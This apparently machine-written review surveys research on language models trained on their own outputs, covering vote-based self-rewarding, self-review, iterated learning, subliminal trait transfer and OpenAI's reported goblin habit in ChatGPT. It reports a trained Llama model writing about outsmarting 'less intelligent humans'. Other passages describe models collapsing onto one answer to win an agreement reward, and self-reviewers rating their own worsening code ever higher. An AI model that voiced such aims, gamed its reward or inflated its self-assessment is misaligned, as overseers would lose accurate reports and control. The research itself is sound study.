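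Whether an ability counts as new also depends on how many attempts one allows. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even random typing would eventually produce a correct proof, given an astronomical number of attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) takes a middle position. The chance of completing a long solution is roughly the product of the chances of getting each step right. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes a 40-step solution less than once in a million attempts, while at 95% per step it succeeds about 13% of the time. Training that only makes existing steps more reliable can thus bring whole problems within reach for the first time, and they would count as new under pass@256.

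Bangera and Gupta (2026) argue in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* that RLVR only concentrates existing abilities, but their small study found that coverage also rose. They followed a model with one billion weights through 13 stages of training. On school mathematics, first-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. Simple classifiers trained to detect reasoning mistakes from the model's internal activity did no better at later stages than at earlier ones. The classifier result fits their view, but the model could already solve nearly all the problems within 256 attempts at the start, which left little room to detect new abilities.

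RLVR seems mostly to make existing abilities more reliable, though it can add some new ones when the training problems are hard enough. Yue and colleagues' mathematics models had between 7 and 32 billion weights, so their figures may not carry over to the much larger models and longer training runs of leading developers. AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and went beyond human play, so training with an outside check can do more than concentrate a model on its existing abilities. Yue and colleagues suggest that language is harder because so many outputs are possible. A language model needs its pretraining to find any right answers at all, but pretraining also keeps it close to what it already does.

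### What practice contributes and what the check contributes

Competence in these loops depends on practice. A right answer can enter the training data only if the model produces it, and the rare abilities that disappear during RLVR are plausibly ones the model happened not to use. But practice alone does not preserve a behaviour, because the model practises wrong answers just as much and the check removes them, as it did with the well-practised weak corner move in Go.

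The check has more influence than the model's starting point over where the model ends up. AlphaGo Zero had no human games to learn from, yet it rediscovered corner sequences that professionals play. The obvious explanation is that both played by the same rules. Likewise, a model that lost some of its skill at addition would probably recover it in STaR's loop, provided it still got a few sums right. But if the answer key ignored carrying, the same loop should teach the model to ignore carrying. In each case the model would move towards whatever the check favours, as in the toy model with a fixed selector.

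Absolute Zero contains something closer to regulation. Once the model solves a type of task every time, proposing it earns no reward, so the model has no incentive to keep practising it. If its success rate later fell to 60%, proposing those tasks would again earn a reward of 0.4, and practice should resume. The skill would then get more practice because it had weakened, which could not happen with any habit of the 2014 robot. Nobody has tested whether this happens, and the incentive comes from a formula that Zhao and colleagues wrote. The formula also rewards difficulty in general rather than protecting any particular skill, so the model could just as well move on to other hard tasks.

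### Dispositions that the check does not score

An answer key does not score tone, layout or the choice between two valid methods. Some of these unscored dispositions grow because they help the model get answers right. In Absolute Zero, the models' answers became longer during training, most of all on tasks they solved by trial and error. The models also often planned their next steps in code comments, although no reward was given for comments.

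Some traits drift even when an outside check selects the outputs. When Zelikman and colleagues stopped showing the model worked examples after the first round, its reasoning looked less and less like them. Keeping the examples in the prompt greatly reduced this drift. The examples helped keep the style stable, while the answer key controlled accuracy, and a developer could have changed either one independently.

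Unscored traits can also become more or less common depending on the answers they appear in. GRPO rewards or penalises an answer as a whole, so a phrase more common in right answers will tend to spread even if it contributes nothing. *AGPO* (2026), a paper from industry, raises the concern that penalising wrong answers can damage their good qualities, such as competent language, and proposes a training method meant to prevent this.

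Content that the check doesn't score can be worrying. While solving a coding task, a Llama model that Zhao and colleagues had trained wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They call this an "uh-oh moment" and report seeing several passages of concern. They don't report how often the model wrote such things before training, so training may have amplified the tendency or left it unchanged. Python checked only whether the final answer was right, so a right answer would have earned the same reward without that sentence.

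## Experiments in which the model judges its own outputs

An answer key favours the same answers however the model changes, but if a developer instead rewards the answers that the model itself rates highly, the standard can shift with the model. This setup is the closest laboratory counterpart to a system that supplies its own standard. Researchers have built it by rewarding attempts that reach the model's most common answer, by rewarding the model's confidence, and by having the model grade its own work.

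### Training on a majority vote

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, replaced the answer key with a vote. Their method, Self-Rewarded Training, repeats four steps:

1. The model writes *n* solutions to each problem in a batch. In most runs, *n* was 32 and a batch held 16 problems.
2. A program extracts the final answers and takes the most common one as the label.
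3. Each solution earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. A reinforcement-learning update makes the rewarded solutions more probable and the others less so.

Suppose 14 of the 32 attempts at 47 + 38 give 85, ten give 75, and the other eight each give a different number. Every solution that ends in 85 earns the reward, and nothing checks whether 85 is right.

The vote is informative because correct answers match, while wrong ones often differ. The correct answer can win nearly every vote even when the model is right only 40% of the time, if its mistakes are spread over many values. But if the model makes the same mistake most of the time, that mistake wins the vote and is rewarded.

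### How three votes restore a disposition

A simplified version of the loop can be worked out by hand. Suppose that a model gives answer A with probability *p* and answer B otherwise. It makes three attempts, the majority becomes the label, and the next model gives A as often as A won the vote. A wins if all three attempts give it, which has probability *p*³, or if exactly two do, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*). The new share is therefore

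*p*′ = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

A share of 0.6 rises to 0.65, 0.72 and 0.80 over three rounds, while a share of 0.4 falls to 0.35, 0.28 and 0.20. A share of exactly 0.5 does not change, but a small deviation from 0.5 grows by about half each round.

This loop passes the test of return. If a developer fine-tunes a model that gives A 95% of the time until it does so only 60% of the time, five rounds of voting bring the share back to 97%. This happens without an anchor of human answers or a reward model that favours A, and it would happen even if A were false. If the developer pushed the share down to 40%, B would take over instead. The outcome therefore depends on the model's history, as it does with the simulated robot but not in the toy loops with an anchor or a fixed selector.

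How often the model exercises a disposition matters here too, since every attempt that gives A is a vote for A. As with low-temperature sampling, the developer chose a rule that favours the majority answer, but the rule doesn't specify which answer that should be.

However, voting doesn't regulate A's share. The share changes each round by *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1), which is almost 10 percentage points at a share of 80%, 5 points at 60% and 2.5 points at 55%. The pull back towards A is therefore weakest when A is close to losing its majority, which is when a system that protected A would need the strongest pull.

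*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) states a matching result for reinforcement learning. If training on a question rewards agreement with the most common sampled answer, the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1, even if that answer is wrong. When there are more than two possible answers, that answer can start well below 50%, because it only has to be more likely than each of the others. The proposition treats each question separately, whereas a real model uses the same weights for all of them.

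### Gains that turn into collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion weights, on three collections of problems and tested it on competition problems from outside those collections. With two of the collections, training with voting did about as well as training with the real answers. With the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, accuracy under voting at first rose as fast as it did with the real answers. It peaked after about 400 to 600 updates, at about double the starting model's accuracy, and then fell sharply. With the real answers, accuracy kept rising gradually.

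The model's reward suddenly rose as its accuracy fell. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. The voting rule rewards agreement, so identical answers earn the maximum reward.

A model in this state has little chance of leaving it, because it learns nothing from identical rewards. Restoring the answer key might not help much either, since 32 wrong answers would also earn identical rewards.

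In another test, Shafayat and colleagues trained the model by having it vote on the 30 competition problems they later tested it on. The model again settled on one answer for nearly every problem, but accuracy stayed high. They suggest that with so few problems, the model settles each one separately and then has no disagreement left to learn from, whereas with a large supply of new problems, training keeps rewarding any shortcut that produces agreement on all of them. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) likewise reports that small datasets prevent collapse.

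Three remedies worked at least for a time. The first was to set aside 1% of the problems, with their real answers, and stop training when accuracy on them peaked. The second was to take all the votes from a frozen copy of the starting model, so that the standard stayed fixed. The last was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, which delayed the collapse considerably. This worked even when the researchers judged easiness by how strongly the model's own attempts agreed, which required no outside information about the answers.

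These results come from one mathematics model, and voting works less well with other models. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested voting on several Qwen and Llama models. Only the mathematics-specialised Qwen models improved, and they did so on both mathematics and science questions. Qwen2.5-3B, a general model, improved on science questions at first but collapsed after 500 updates, as its outputs converged on a single answer.

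They also tested a reward for self-certainty, meaning the model's confidence in what it writes. Performance collapsed in every setting. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) compared four confidence-based rewards on programming problems and found a milder version of the same pattern. Training helped at first by reducing the model's uncertainty, but longer training risked reinforcing wrong solutions. A confidence reward lacks the safeguard that scattered wrong answers provide, because a model can become more confident about everything at once.

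What a model learned before voting began strongly affects how much voting improves it. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion weights on 43,500 mathematics problems, using worked reasoning that ended in correct answers, and voting then improved the model. When they used only the final solutions to the same problems, voting produced no substantial improvement. Further pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematics increased the gains, but only when combined with the worked reasoning. Although the vote used no outside answers, the winning answers depended heavily on earlier training with material that someone had already checked.

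### Why wrong votes can still produce good updates

It is surprising that voting works when it rewards so many wrong answers. To find out why, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, compared how votes and real answers change a model's weights. Each update has a direction in the space of all the weights. The cosine between two updates is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed.

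Even two updates based on real answers differ if they use different problems. For Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, the cosine between two such updates was 0.647, the same as between a vote-based update and one based on real answers to different problems. After correcting for the choice of problems, Wilson and colleagues could not distinguish the average directions of the two kinds of update in any of the five models they tested.

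This happens because training on each problem updates the same weights. In a batch of 64 to 128 problems, less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a given problem comes from training on that problem, and the rest comes from the other problems. In the first training batch, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer, but the researchers estimated that the combined update still made right answers more likely on 82% of those problems.

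The errors tend to cancel if each wrong label pushes the weights in an unrelated direction, because the combined error from *B* problems then grows only as √*B*, as in a random walk. Correct labels share a direction, so their combined effect grows in proportion to *B* once the batch is large enough. The error relative to the signal then shrinks as 1/√*B*, so a batch four times as large halves it. But errors that share a direction also grow in proportion to *B*, so a larger batch doesn't reduce them relative to the signal.

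Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting correct labels in two ways. Reversing 20% or 30% of them at random left the average direction of the update unchanged. They then reversed about the same shares by a rule, marking the longest right solutions as wrong and the shortest wrong ones as right. The cosine with the true update fell to 0.29 at 20% and to −0.13 at 31%, where the update pointed slightly away from the right answers. Rewarding confidence also produces errors that follow a pattern, because it favours the same kind of response on every problem.

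Votes can therefore track real answers closely and still lead to collapse. Wilson and colleagues followed training for 20 updates, during which the model still made different mistakes on different problems. By the time Shafayat and colleagues' model collapsed, it was making the same mistake on every problem. Its errors then shared a direction, so by Wilson and colleagues' criterion they should no longer cancel.

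A stock answer might become common first on very hard problems, where the attempts differ so much that a few identical answers can win the vote. This is a conjecture, but it would fit the earlier collapse on the harder collection. Batch size may also have contributed. Shafayat and colleagues used 16 problems per update, while Wilson and colleagues estimate that in their own model the shared signal starts to dominate at roughly 40 to 50. But unrelated errors also average out over successive small updates, so batch size is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

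In the shorter runs, the gap between average reward and true accuracy had already widened from 9 to 15 percentage points when the model trained on votes, but stayed at 9 to 10 when it trained on real answers. The errors also accumulated slightly faster from update to update than unrelated errors would. After 20 updates, Wilson and colleagues tested both models on 500 mathematics problems, taking the majority answer from 64 attempts at each. Training on votes had raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.2%, and training on real answers had raised it to 84.5%.

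The two papers disagree about frozen labels. Shafayat and colleagues found that training on votes from the frozen starting model gave similar accuracy to training on votes from the current model, and was much steadier. Wilson and colleagues found that frozen votes were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but produced far less of the correct update, and they recommend using the current model and new problems to keep the errors unrelated. Both could be right, since the first finding is about whether a long run stays stable and the second is about how much the model learns from a single update. Updating the labels as the model changes may help early in training and become dangerous later.

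### Models that grade and review their own work

Voting requires answers that can be compared automatically. Two programs can look different but do the same thing, so *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* calls for a measure of equivalence that would let agreement-based methods be used for code. An essay or a piece of advice may have no final answer to count.

A developer can prompt a model to judge its own answers, then train it on those verdicts. Yuan and colleagues proposed this in 2024 and called it "self-rewarding language models". Zhang, Yao and colleagues note that prompting the model to judge takes a lot of computing, so developers typically work in separate rounds, in which the model writes a batch of answers, judges them, and is then trained on the resulting preferences. Some later methods combine several internal judges to make the reward more reliable.

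A model's judgement may also be biased towards text like its own. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) cites evidence of this from earlier experiments with language models as judges. A model may prefer its own text because that text is better, which is not a bias. But if it prefers the text because it is familiar, that preference could sustain dispositions that no answer key scores. For example, if a judge favours numbered lists because the model usually writes them, training on its verdicts makes lists more common, which could strengthen the judge's preference. This would work like the three-vote example, with familiarity in place of a majority. Evidence that judges have such preferences does not yet show that a training loop reinforces them.

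Song and colleagues compared self-review with fixed checks by retraining four code-writing models on their own programs for five rounds. In each round, the current model wrote programs and then trained on 5,000 of them. One group of models had no review. Another used fixed rules that accepted either programs that compiled or programs that were long enough and not too repetitive. A third used the model's own judgement. The model wrote 20,000 programs, and the researchers kept either the quarter most predictable to the model or the quarter it rated most strongly as "good" rather than "bad".

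| Model | Start | No review | Best fixed check | Best self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1 / 29.4 | 7.3 / 1.9 | 7.9 / 3.4 | 10.4 / 5.8 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4 / 49.2 | 10.4 / 17.2 | 9.2 / 9.8 | 12.2 / 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2 / 58.2 | 4.3 / 8.2 | 9.8 / 12.7 | 12.2 / 7.1 |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7 / 38.8 | 13.4 / 21.4 | 17.1 / 9.0 | 13.4 / 17.5 |

*Percentage of attempts that solved the problem after five rounds, on two programming benchmarks (HumanEval+ / MBPP+). "Best" means best on HumanEval+. From Song and colleagues.*

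Every method left every model far below its starting point. Self-review gave the best final result on HumanEval+ for three of the four models. On MBPP+, it did so only for SantaCoder, and two models did best with no review. The table therefore shows no consistent ranking of the three methods.

Song and colleagues conclude that stable training of this kind needs outside verification. Their own experiment supports that view less well than the experiments with answer keys do, because neither of its fixed rules checks whether a program solves its problem. In the fifth round for Qwen2.5-Coder, about 90% of the programs that passed the compile check ran successfully, compared with 32% of those that passed self-review. Yet the model trained with the compile check had lost about three quarters of its HumanEval+ score. The methods also differed in strictness, since self-review discarded three quarters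 of the candidates and the compile check only about a tenth. A fairer trial of outside verification would have kept only programs that passed a set of tests.

The most worrying result, in the clearest case, is that the model's "good" or "bad" ratings of its own programs rose over the rounds while fewer of its solutions were correct. Song and colleagues describe this as a rubber stamp. They prove that in the extreme case, where everything the model writes has the same chance of being accepted, training on the accepted programs is the same as training on all of them. This is because review changes the training data only by favouring programs that are more likely to be accepted. A reviewer that approves 95% of good and bad programs alike is therefore no better than no reviewer.

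The rising ratings could still have made a useful filter if they ranked better programs above worse ones, because the experiment always kept the highest-rated quarter. The theorem applies only once the model no longer distinguishes between its programs. Song and colleagues also prove that if a model's acceptance decisions stay close to those of a fixed outside reviewer who accepts a reasonable share of programs, training on either one's selections uses nearly the same data. Self-review may therefore work if someone keeps checking it against an outside standard.

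### Self-improvement as sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a model can improve by learning only from itself through "sharpening", in which training shifts probability towards the answers the model already favours when it compares its own attempts. If a model gets a problem right in 60% of attempts, the majority answer will usually be right, and training on that answer can teach the model to get the problem right on nearly every attempt. In the strict version of this account, voting cannot correct a problem on which the majority is wrong.

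Later work mostly supports the idea of sharpening but not such a strict limit. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* describes a model trained on its own rewards as converging towards a sharpened version of its initial distribution. Training succeeds at first and later collapses. The paper also reports that how long a model trains before collapsing predicts how much it can gain from reinforcement learning. That would make sense if both depend on how often the model's initially preferred answers are right.

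After 20 updates with voting, the accuracy of Wilson and colleagues' model on the 500 mathematics problems had risen by about 24 percentage points for a single attempt, but by less than 3 points for a majority vote over 64 attempts. Most of the improvement therefore came from more reliably producing the answers that had already been winning the vote.

Some wrong majorities did change, however. Among the hardest test problems, 66 initially had a wrong majority answer, and 13 of these had a right one after 20 updates. That is about three times the rate at which majorities changed between two sets of attempts by the same model. Almost none of the test problems were in the training data, so learning from other problems must have corrected these answers. The toy example leaves out this kind of improvement because it has only one question.

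A model's outputs may also contain better evidence of correctness than voting uses. Zhang, Yao and colleagues recorded which final answer the model gave the highest probability at each stage of its reasoning. On a general-knowledge test, this matched the answer eventually given at an average of 82% of stages in correct solutions, compared with 24% in incorrect ones. They used this consistency as a reward, with a bonus for exploring unlikely steps. The reward identified right answers more steadily during training than voting did, but the final scores differed little. On one mathematics benchmark, a model with 3 billion weights reached 68.2% with this reward, 67.8% with voting and 67.4% with GRPO and real answers.

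Shared weights also change what to expect from the test of return. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to one question 95% of the time, and a developer reduces this to 60% before resuming training by majority vote. If the model trains only on that question, the wrong answer should come back, as in the three-vote example. If the batch also contains a hundred other questions, the vote on that question would hardly influence its answer, and the other questions might well push the model towards the right one. A disposition that appears in the answers to many questions, such as the stock answer in the collapsed model, is more likely to return, because each majority vote for it pushes the shared weights in the same direction.

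## Traits followed from one model to the next, in experiments and in ChatGPT

A disposition can also come back because every model in the line starts with a leaning towards it. Cognitive scientists studied this long before anyone trained language models on their own output, because people also learn language from others who were once learners themselves. They call this process iterated learning. Their results help interpret a case at OpenAI, where successive ChatGPT models mentioned goblins more and more often.

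### What a chain of learners converges on

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, work out where such a chain ends up if its learners follow Bayes' rule. Each learner begins with a prior, which gives every possible language a probability before the learner has heard anything. After hearing utterances *d* from the previous learner, it revises the probability of each language *h*:

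P(*h* | *d*) = P(*d* | *h*) P(*h*) / P(*d*).

The learner then picks a language at random according to the revised probabilities and produces utterances for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish prove that, far enough down the chain, the probability that a learner speaks a given language equals that language's prior probability, whatever the first learner spoke.

Suppose models in a chain have one of two styles. Models with the list style answer with a list 90% of the time, and those with the prose style do so 10% of the time. All the models share a prior of 70% for the list style, and each sees one answer from its predecessor. A model whose predecessor has the list style then has an 88% chance of having it too, compared with 28% if its predecessor has the prose style. Switches in the two directions balance when 70% of models have the list style. If the first model has the prose style, the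 chance of the list style is 28% after one generation, 45% after two, and 65% after five.

This happens because the first model's answers enter the chain only once, while the prior affects every learner. Giving each learner more data slows the convergence but doesn't change where it ends. With one answer per learner, the gap from 70% halves in a little over one generation. With five, halving takes about twenty generations.

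This chain passes the test of return, but it returns to the learners' prior rather than to anything they have practised. If a developer forced every model to write prose for twenty generations and then stopped, the share of lists would still rise back towards 70%. In the simulated robot, a pattern unused for that long would have faded. The leaning towards lists survives without use because each new learner arrives with it.

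The theorem depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that every learner has the same prior, learns only from its predecessor, and knows how likely each language is to produce each utterance. It also assumes that the chain can move from any language to any other. If learners copied without error, the first learner's language would persist, as in the toy model without an anchor or selector. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats the effect of mixing learners with different biases as an open question.

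For recursive training, the theorem's most important assumption is that every learner has the same prior. Griffiths and Kalish use "prior" for everything that affects how easily a learner adopts a language, including what it has learned from other data. For a language model, that would include its pretraining. The prior stays fixed if a developer restarts from the same base model each round, as Zelikman and colleagues did in STaR. If each round instead continues from the last model's weights, the next model starts with whatever the last one learned. The theorem then no longer applies, and a trait the model practises could in principle become part of the prior.

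If learners always adopt the most probable language instead of picking one at random, the outcome depends on both the prior and the data. In the example with one answer per learner, each model would adopt the style of the answer it saw, and the chain would spend half its time in each style despite the 70% prior. With a prior above 90%, every model would choose lists whatever answer it saw.

People seem to behave roughly as the theory predicts. In *Iterated Learning*, Kalish and colleagues (2007) had each participant learn a relationship between two quantities from the previous participant's responses, and over successive participants the responses converged on the learners' biases. In *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, Chazelle and Wang (2016) conclude that iterated learning is "not self-sustaining", because learners are eventually taught only what they already know. They also prove that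 lengthening the training sessions slightly and steadily can prevent this. Similarly, when synthetic data replace old data, sample sizes have to grow to contain the error.

### Chains of language models

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, tested the idea on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral. They assume that each learner adopts the most probable hypothesis, and predict that the chain will settle on a peak of the prior rather than reproduce the whole prior. If the prior favours lists by 70% to 30%, such a chain would end up producing only lists. This doesn't always happen, because in the two-style example single noisy answers can keep switching a chain from one style to the other.

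In their first experiment, Ren and colleagues showed a model which sets of objects had turned on a light and asked it to guess the rule for which objects were responsible. The model then wrote new examples from its rule, and a fresh copy of the model guessed the rule from those. To bias the guesses, the researchers named one object "screen" and added a remark to the instructions about turning off the screen. Over the generations, the models increasingly settled on rules in which the screen was off. When the examples gave only weak evidence about the rule, the models became practically certain to choose such a rule at five of the six bias strengths tried. Stronger evidence slowed or prevented this shift.

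The second experiment used language models' existing tendency to favour common words. Ren and colleagues had a model invent acronyms, using its last batch of 20 as the examples for the next. When 4 of the first 20 acronyms were common words, the share of common words ended at about 94%, and when 10 were, it ended at about 96%. When only 2 were, it ended at 44%, so the starting examples could still affect the final share. Passing on only the rarer acronyms kept the final share between 22% and 50%.

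In both experiments, the models learned only from examples in their prompts, so their weights did not change. Ren and colleagues also fine-tuned a Llama model with 7 billion weights on its own responses, which another model had ranked for helpfulness. The responses grew longer during training, and telling the judging model to prefer concise answers slowed the growth. This is weaker evidence about priors, because the preference for length may have come from the judging model.

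Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, came closer to the conditions of the theorem. They ran ten generations with two 7-billion-parameter models, each time fine-tuning a fresh copy of the base model on 50,000 passages from the previous generation. Some chains began with ordinary text and others with passages from a highly regular artificial grammar. They measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. In the chains that began with ordinary text, this score rose to 0.47 and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth generation. In those that began with the regular text, it rose from 0.52 to 0.54 and then fell to 0.33.

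Different starting texts therefore led to similar scores, as one would expect if the base model's leanings determined the outcome. But the scores could also be similar because the sampling settings favoured likely words in both sets of chains. Nor do similar scores show that the texts themselves became alike. Keeping the 70% of passages that a larger model rated best sustained the score, while keeping a random 70% did not.

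*Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) describes this kind of drift as text slowly becoming optimised for models' preferences instead of people's. The acronym experiment fits this description well. Each model has to produce acronyms for the chain to continue, but common words would take over even if earlier models had produced few of them. Producing acronyms therefore passes on the preference for common words but isn't what maintains it.

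### A liking for owls, passed on through numbers

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model can acquire a trait from data with no visible connection to it, unlike in iterated learning, where the learner sees examples of what it picks up. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with openly available models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) and found the effect real but fragile.

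The researchers use a harmless trait, such as a liking for owls. They tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers, such as 378, 232, 489. A program discards any continuation that contains anything except numbers and separators. The researchers fine-tune a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining continuations, without the instruction about owls, then ask for its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each. If the transfer works, the student names owls more often than it did before fine-tuning, although the continuations mention no animals.

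One proposed explanation is that a model's tokens are entangled, so training that makes one more probable does the same to certain others. Zur and colleagues, as summarised by Nief and colleagues, give the example of "owl" and "087". A teacher made more likely to say "owl" would write "087" slightly more often, and a student trained to write "087" would become more likely to name owls. Schrodi and colleagues traced the transfer to the few places where the teacher's instruction changes which digit it predicts. When they excluded those digits from training, the transfer disappeared.

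If this is right, the student should need to start from the same model as the teacher, or a closely related one. The connection between owls and 087 happens to exist in one set of weights, and different weights would presumably have different connections. In the experiments with Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba, the student and teacher were the same model, but only the teacher was given the instruction.

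Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends on how the student is trained. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. A number called the rank limits how complex the correction can be. Cloud and colleagues had used rank 8 for their open models and found the effect for only a few animals. At rank 64, Nief and colleagues also found strong transfer for owls and eagles, but never for dolphins. The effect faded at very high ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

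Their most detailed figures are for wolves, which the untrained Qwen model named in 8.9% of its answers:

| Rank of the correction | Answers naming wolves |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% |
| 8 | 20.8% |
| 32 | 50.4% |
| 128 | 37.1% |
| 512 | 10.3% |

*Students trained and tested with Qwen's default system prompt. From Nief and colleagues.*

The system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation, mattered just as much. Qwen's default prompt begins by telling the model that it is Qwen. The rank-32 student named wolves in half its answers with this prompt, but in only 12.9% with an empty one. For cats and eagles, switching on the learned correction only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect, while switching it on at every other word produced very little. The student had learned something closer to "name this animal after seeing the word Qwen" than to a general liking for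 the animal.

The title's claim that subliminal learning is a LoRA artifact may not hold for every model. Cloud and colleagues got their strongest and most consistent results from OpenAI's models, using a fine-tuning service whose method OpenAI does not disclose. Nief and colleagues also mention that Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) transferred traits more reliably with a trained steering vector, a fixed adjustment to a model's internal activity, than with an instruction.

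Subliminal learning makes it harder to test whether exercising a trait helps it survive. If a liking for owls survived in a loop whose training data never mentioned owls, that wouldn't show that exercising it made no difference, because the data might still contain numbers that the liking had influenced. A stricter test would replace the excluded outputs with ones from a model that never had the trait. Nief and colleagues studied only a single step from teacher to student, so their results don't show whether a trait would survive several such steps or fade after the first.

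### How the goblins spread

A perspective paper, *On the Amplification of Linguistic Bias through Unintentional Self-reinforcement Learning* (2023), suggested that language models might reinforce their own habits of vocabulary and tone. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a possible case in ChatGPT.

OpenAI first noticed the pattern in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so staff checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include those words. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The company was not especially alarmed. It does not give the starting rates, so the words could still have been very rare.

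The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that most mentions of goblins came from "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT. Its system prompt asked for playful language and an appreciation of the world's strangeness. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The prompt explained only part of this. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI had used a reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style. The company compared outputs for the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward tended to score the outputs containing either word higher. The preference was therefore widespread, though this percentage doesn't measure its strength. Even a modest preference can compound over repeated updates, as in the toy model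 with a fixed selector.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet mentions of goblins also became more common without it. OpenAI tracked both rates over the course of training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion, though the rate without the prompt was much lower to begin with. The company concludes that the behaviour transferred from one setting to the other, which is plausible because both settings use the same weights.

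OpenAI also describes a second route. Developers often fine-tune a model on outputs written during reinforcement learning. If the reward has made goblins more common in those outputs, fine-tuning on them makes the model more likely to mention goblins, and its next outputs may contain still more. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, but most mentions of frogs were relevant.

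OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 fell. It also filtered creature words out of its training data and removed the reward that favoured them. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy option. The Indian Express, in *OpenAI's 'goblin' problem*, quotes a user who found that the model kept calling software bugs gremlins and goblins. OpenAI resorted to instructing the model in Codex, its coding tool, never to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant to the request. The Decoder reproduces the instruction in *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

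### Was the goblin habit self-sustaining?

The ChatGPT case looks more like a self-sustaining habit than any of the laboratory experiments do. A model's use of a phrase seems to have helped make the phrase more common in its successors, although nobody at OpenAI wanted that. The evidence for each part of this comparison is uneven.

*Exercise* has some support, because the reward could only favour goblins the model had already produced, and the model's outputs later turned up in the fine-tuning data. But finding goblins in the data doesn't show how much difference they made. Reuse alone should roughly preserve the existing rate of goblins, as in the loops without selection, or make a minority word rarer at a low temperature. For reuse to increase the goblins, something probably had to favour the outputs that contained them. If OpenAI chose highly rewarded outputs for fine-tuning, the same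 reward would have favoured goblins twice, during reinforcement learning and again in the choice of examples.

Mentions of goblins fell after March, but OpenAI had withdrawn a prompt that elicited them, which did not change GPT-5.4's weights. The fall therefore does not show whether the habit would *lapse*. To test this, OpenAI would have to continue training without the reward or any examples of the habit, then count how often the model still mentioned goblins.

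GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI corrected the process, so the rise in goblin mentions with that model, after a fall in March, was not a recovery from the correction. The Codex instruction can't be used to test for a return either. OpenAI published a command that removes it, but if the goblins reappear when someone runs that command, the instruction had only suppressed them.

Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests *regulation* except by staff, who noticed the goblins and changed the training. OpenAI found the raccoons and pigeons while investigating the original problem and does not describe them as a response to filtering, although they could look like substitutes for the filtered goblins.

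### Separating the reward from the reused outputs

OpenAI's account of the cause comes from its own investigation, and it has not released the underlying data. The company also removed the reward and filtered the training data in the same fix, so even if goblins disappeared from later models, that would not show which measure had worked.

A controlled experiment could separate them. OpenAI could start four training runs from the same saved model and vary only whether the creature-favouring reward is active and whether the reused outputs contain creatures:

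| | Reused outputs keep their creatures | Creatures edited out of reused outputs |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward active** | both causes at work | transfer of the rewarded behaviour |
| **Reward removed** | reused outputs | neither |

*Which cause could spread goblins in each of the four runs.*

Editing out the creatures would be better than deleting whole answers, which would also change the mix of topics and styles. The researchers would then count goblins in ordinary conversations without the Nerdy prompt. If transfer caused most of the goblins, the two runs with the reward should produce similar numbers of them. If the reused outputs mattered, editing them should reduce the goblins whether or not the reward was active.

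The run with no reward and unedited outputs is the best test of whether the habit sustains itself, especially over several generations. If the rate of goblin mentions held steady there but fell in the run with no reward and edited outputs, the model's own mentions would be sustaining the habit, though perhaps only through copying. A steady rise would be more surprising, and would suggest that some other reward, the sampling settings or a bias in the network favoured goblins. OpenAI could also halve the rate partway through and see whether it recovered.

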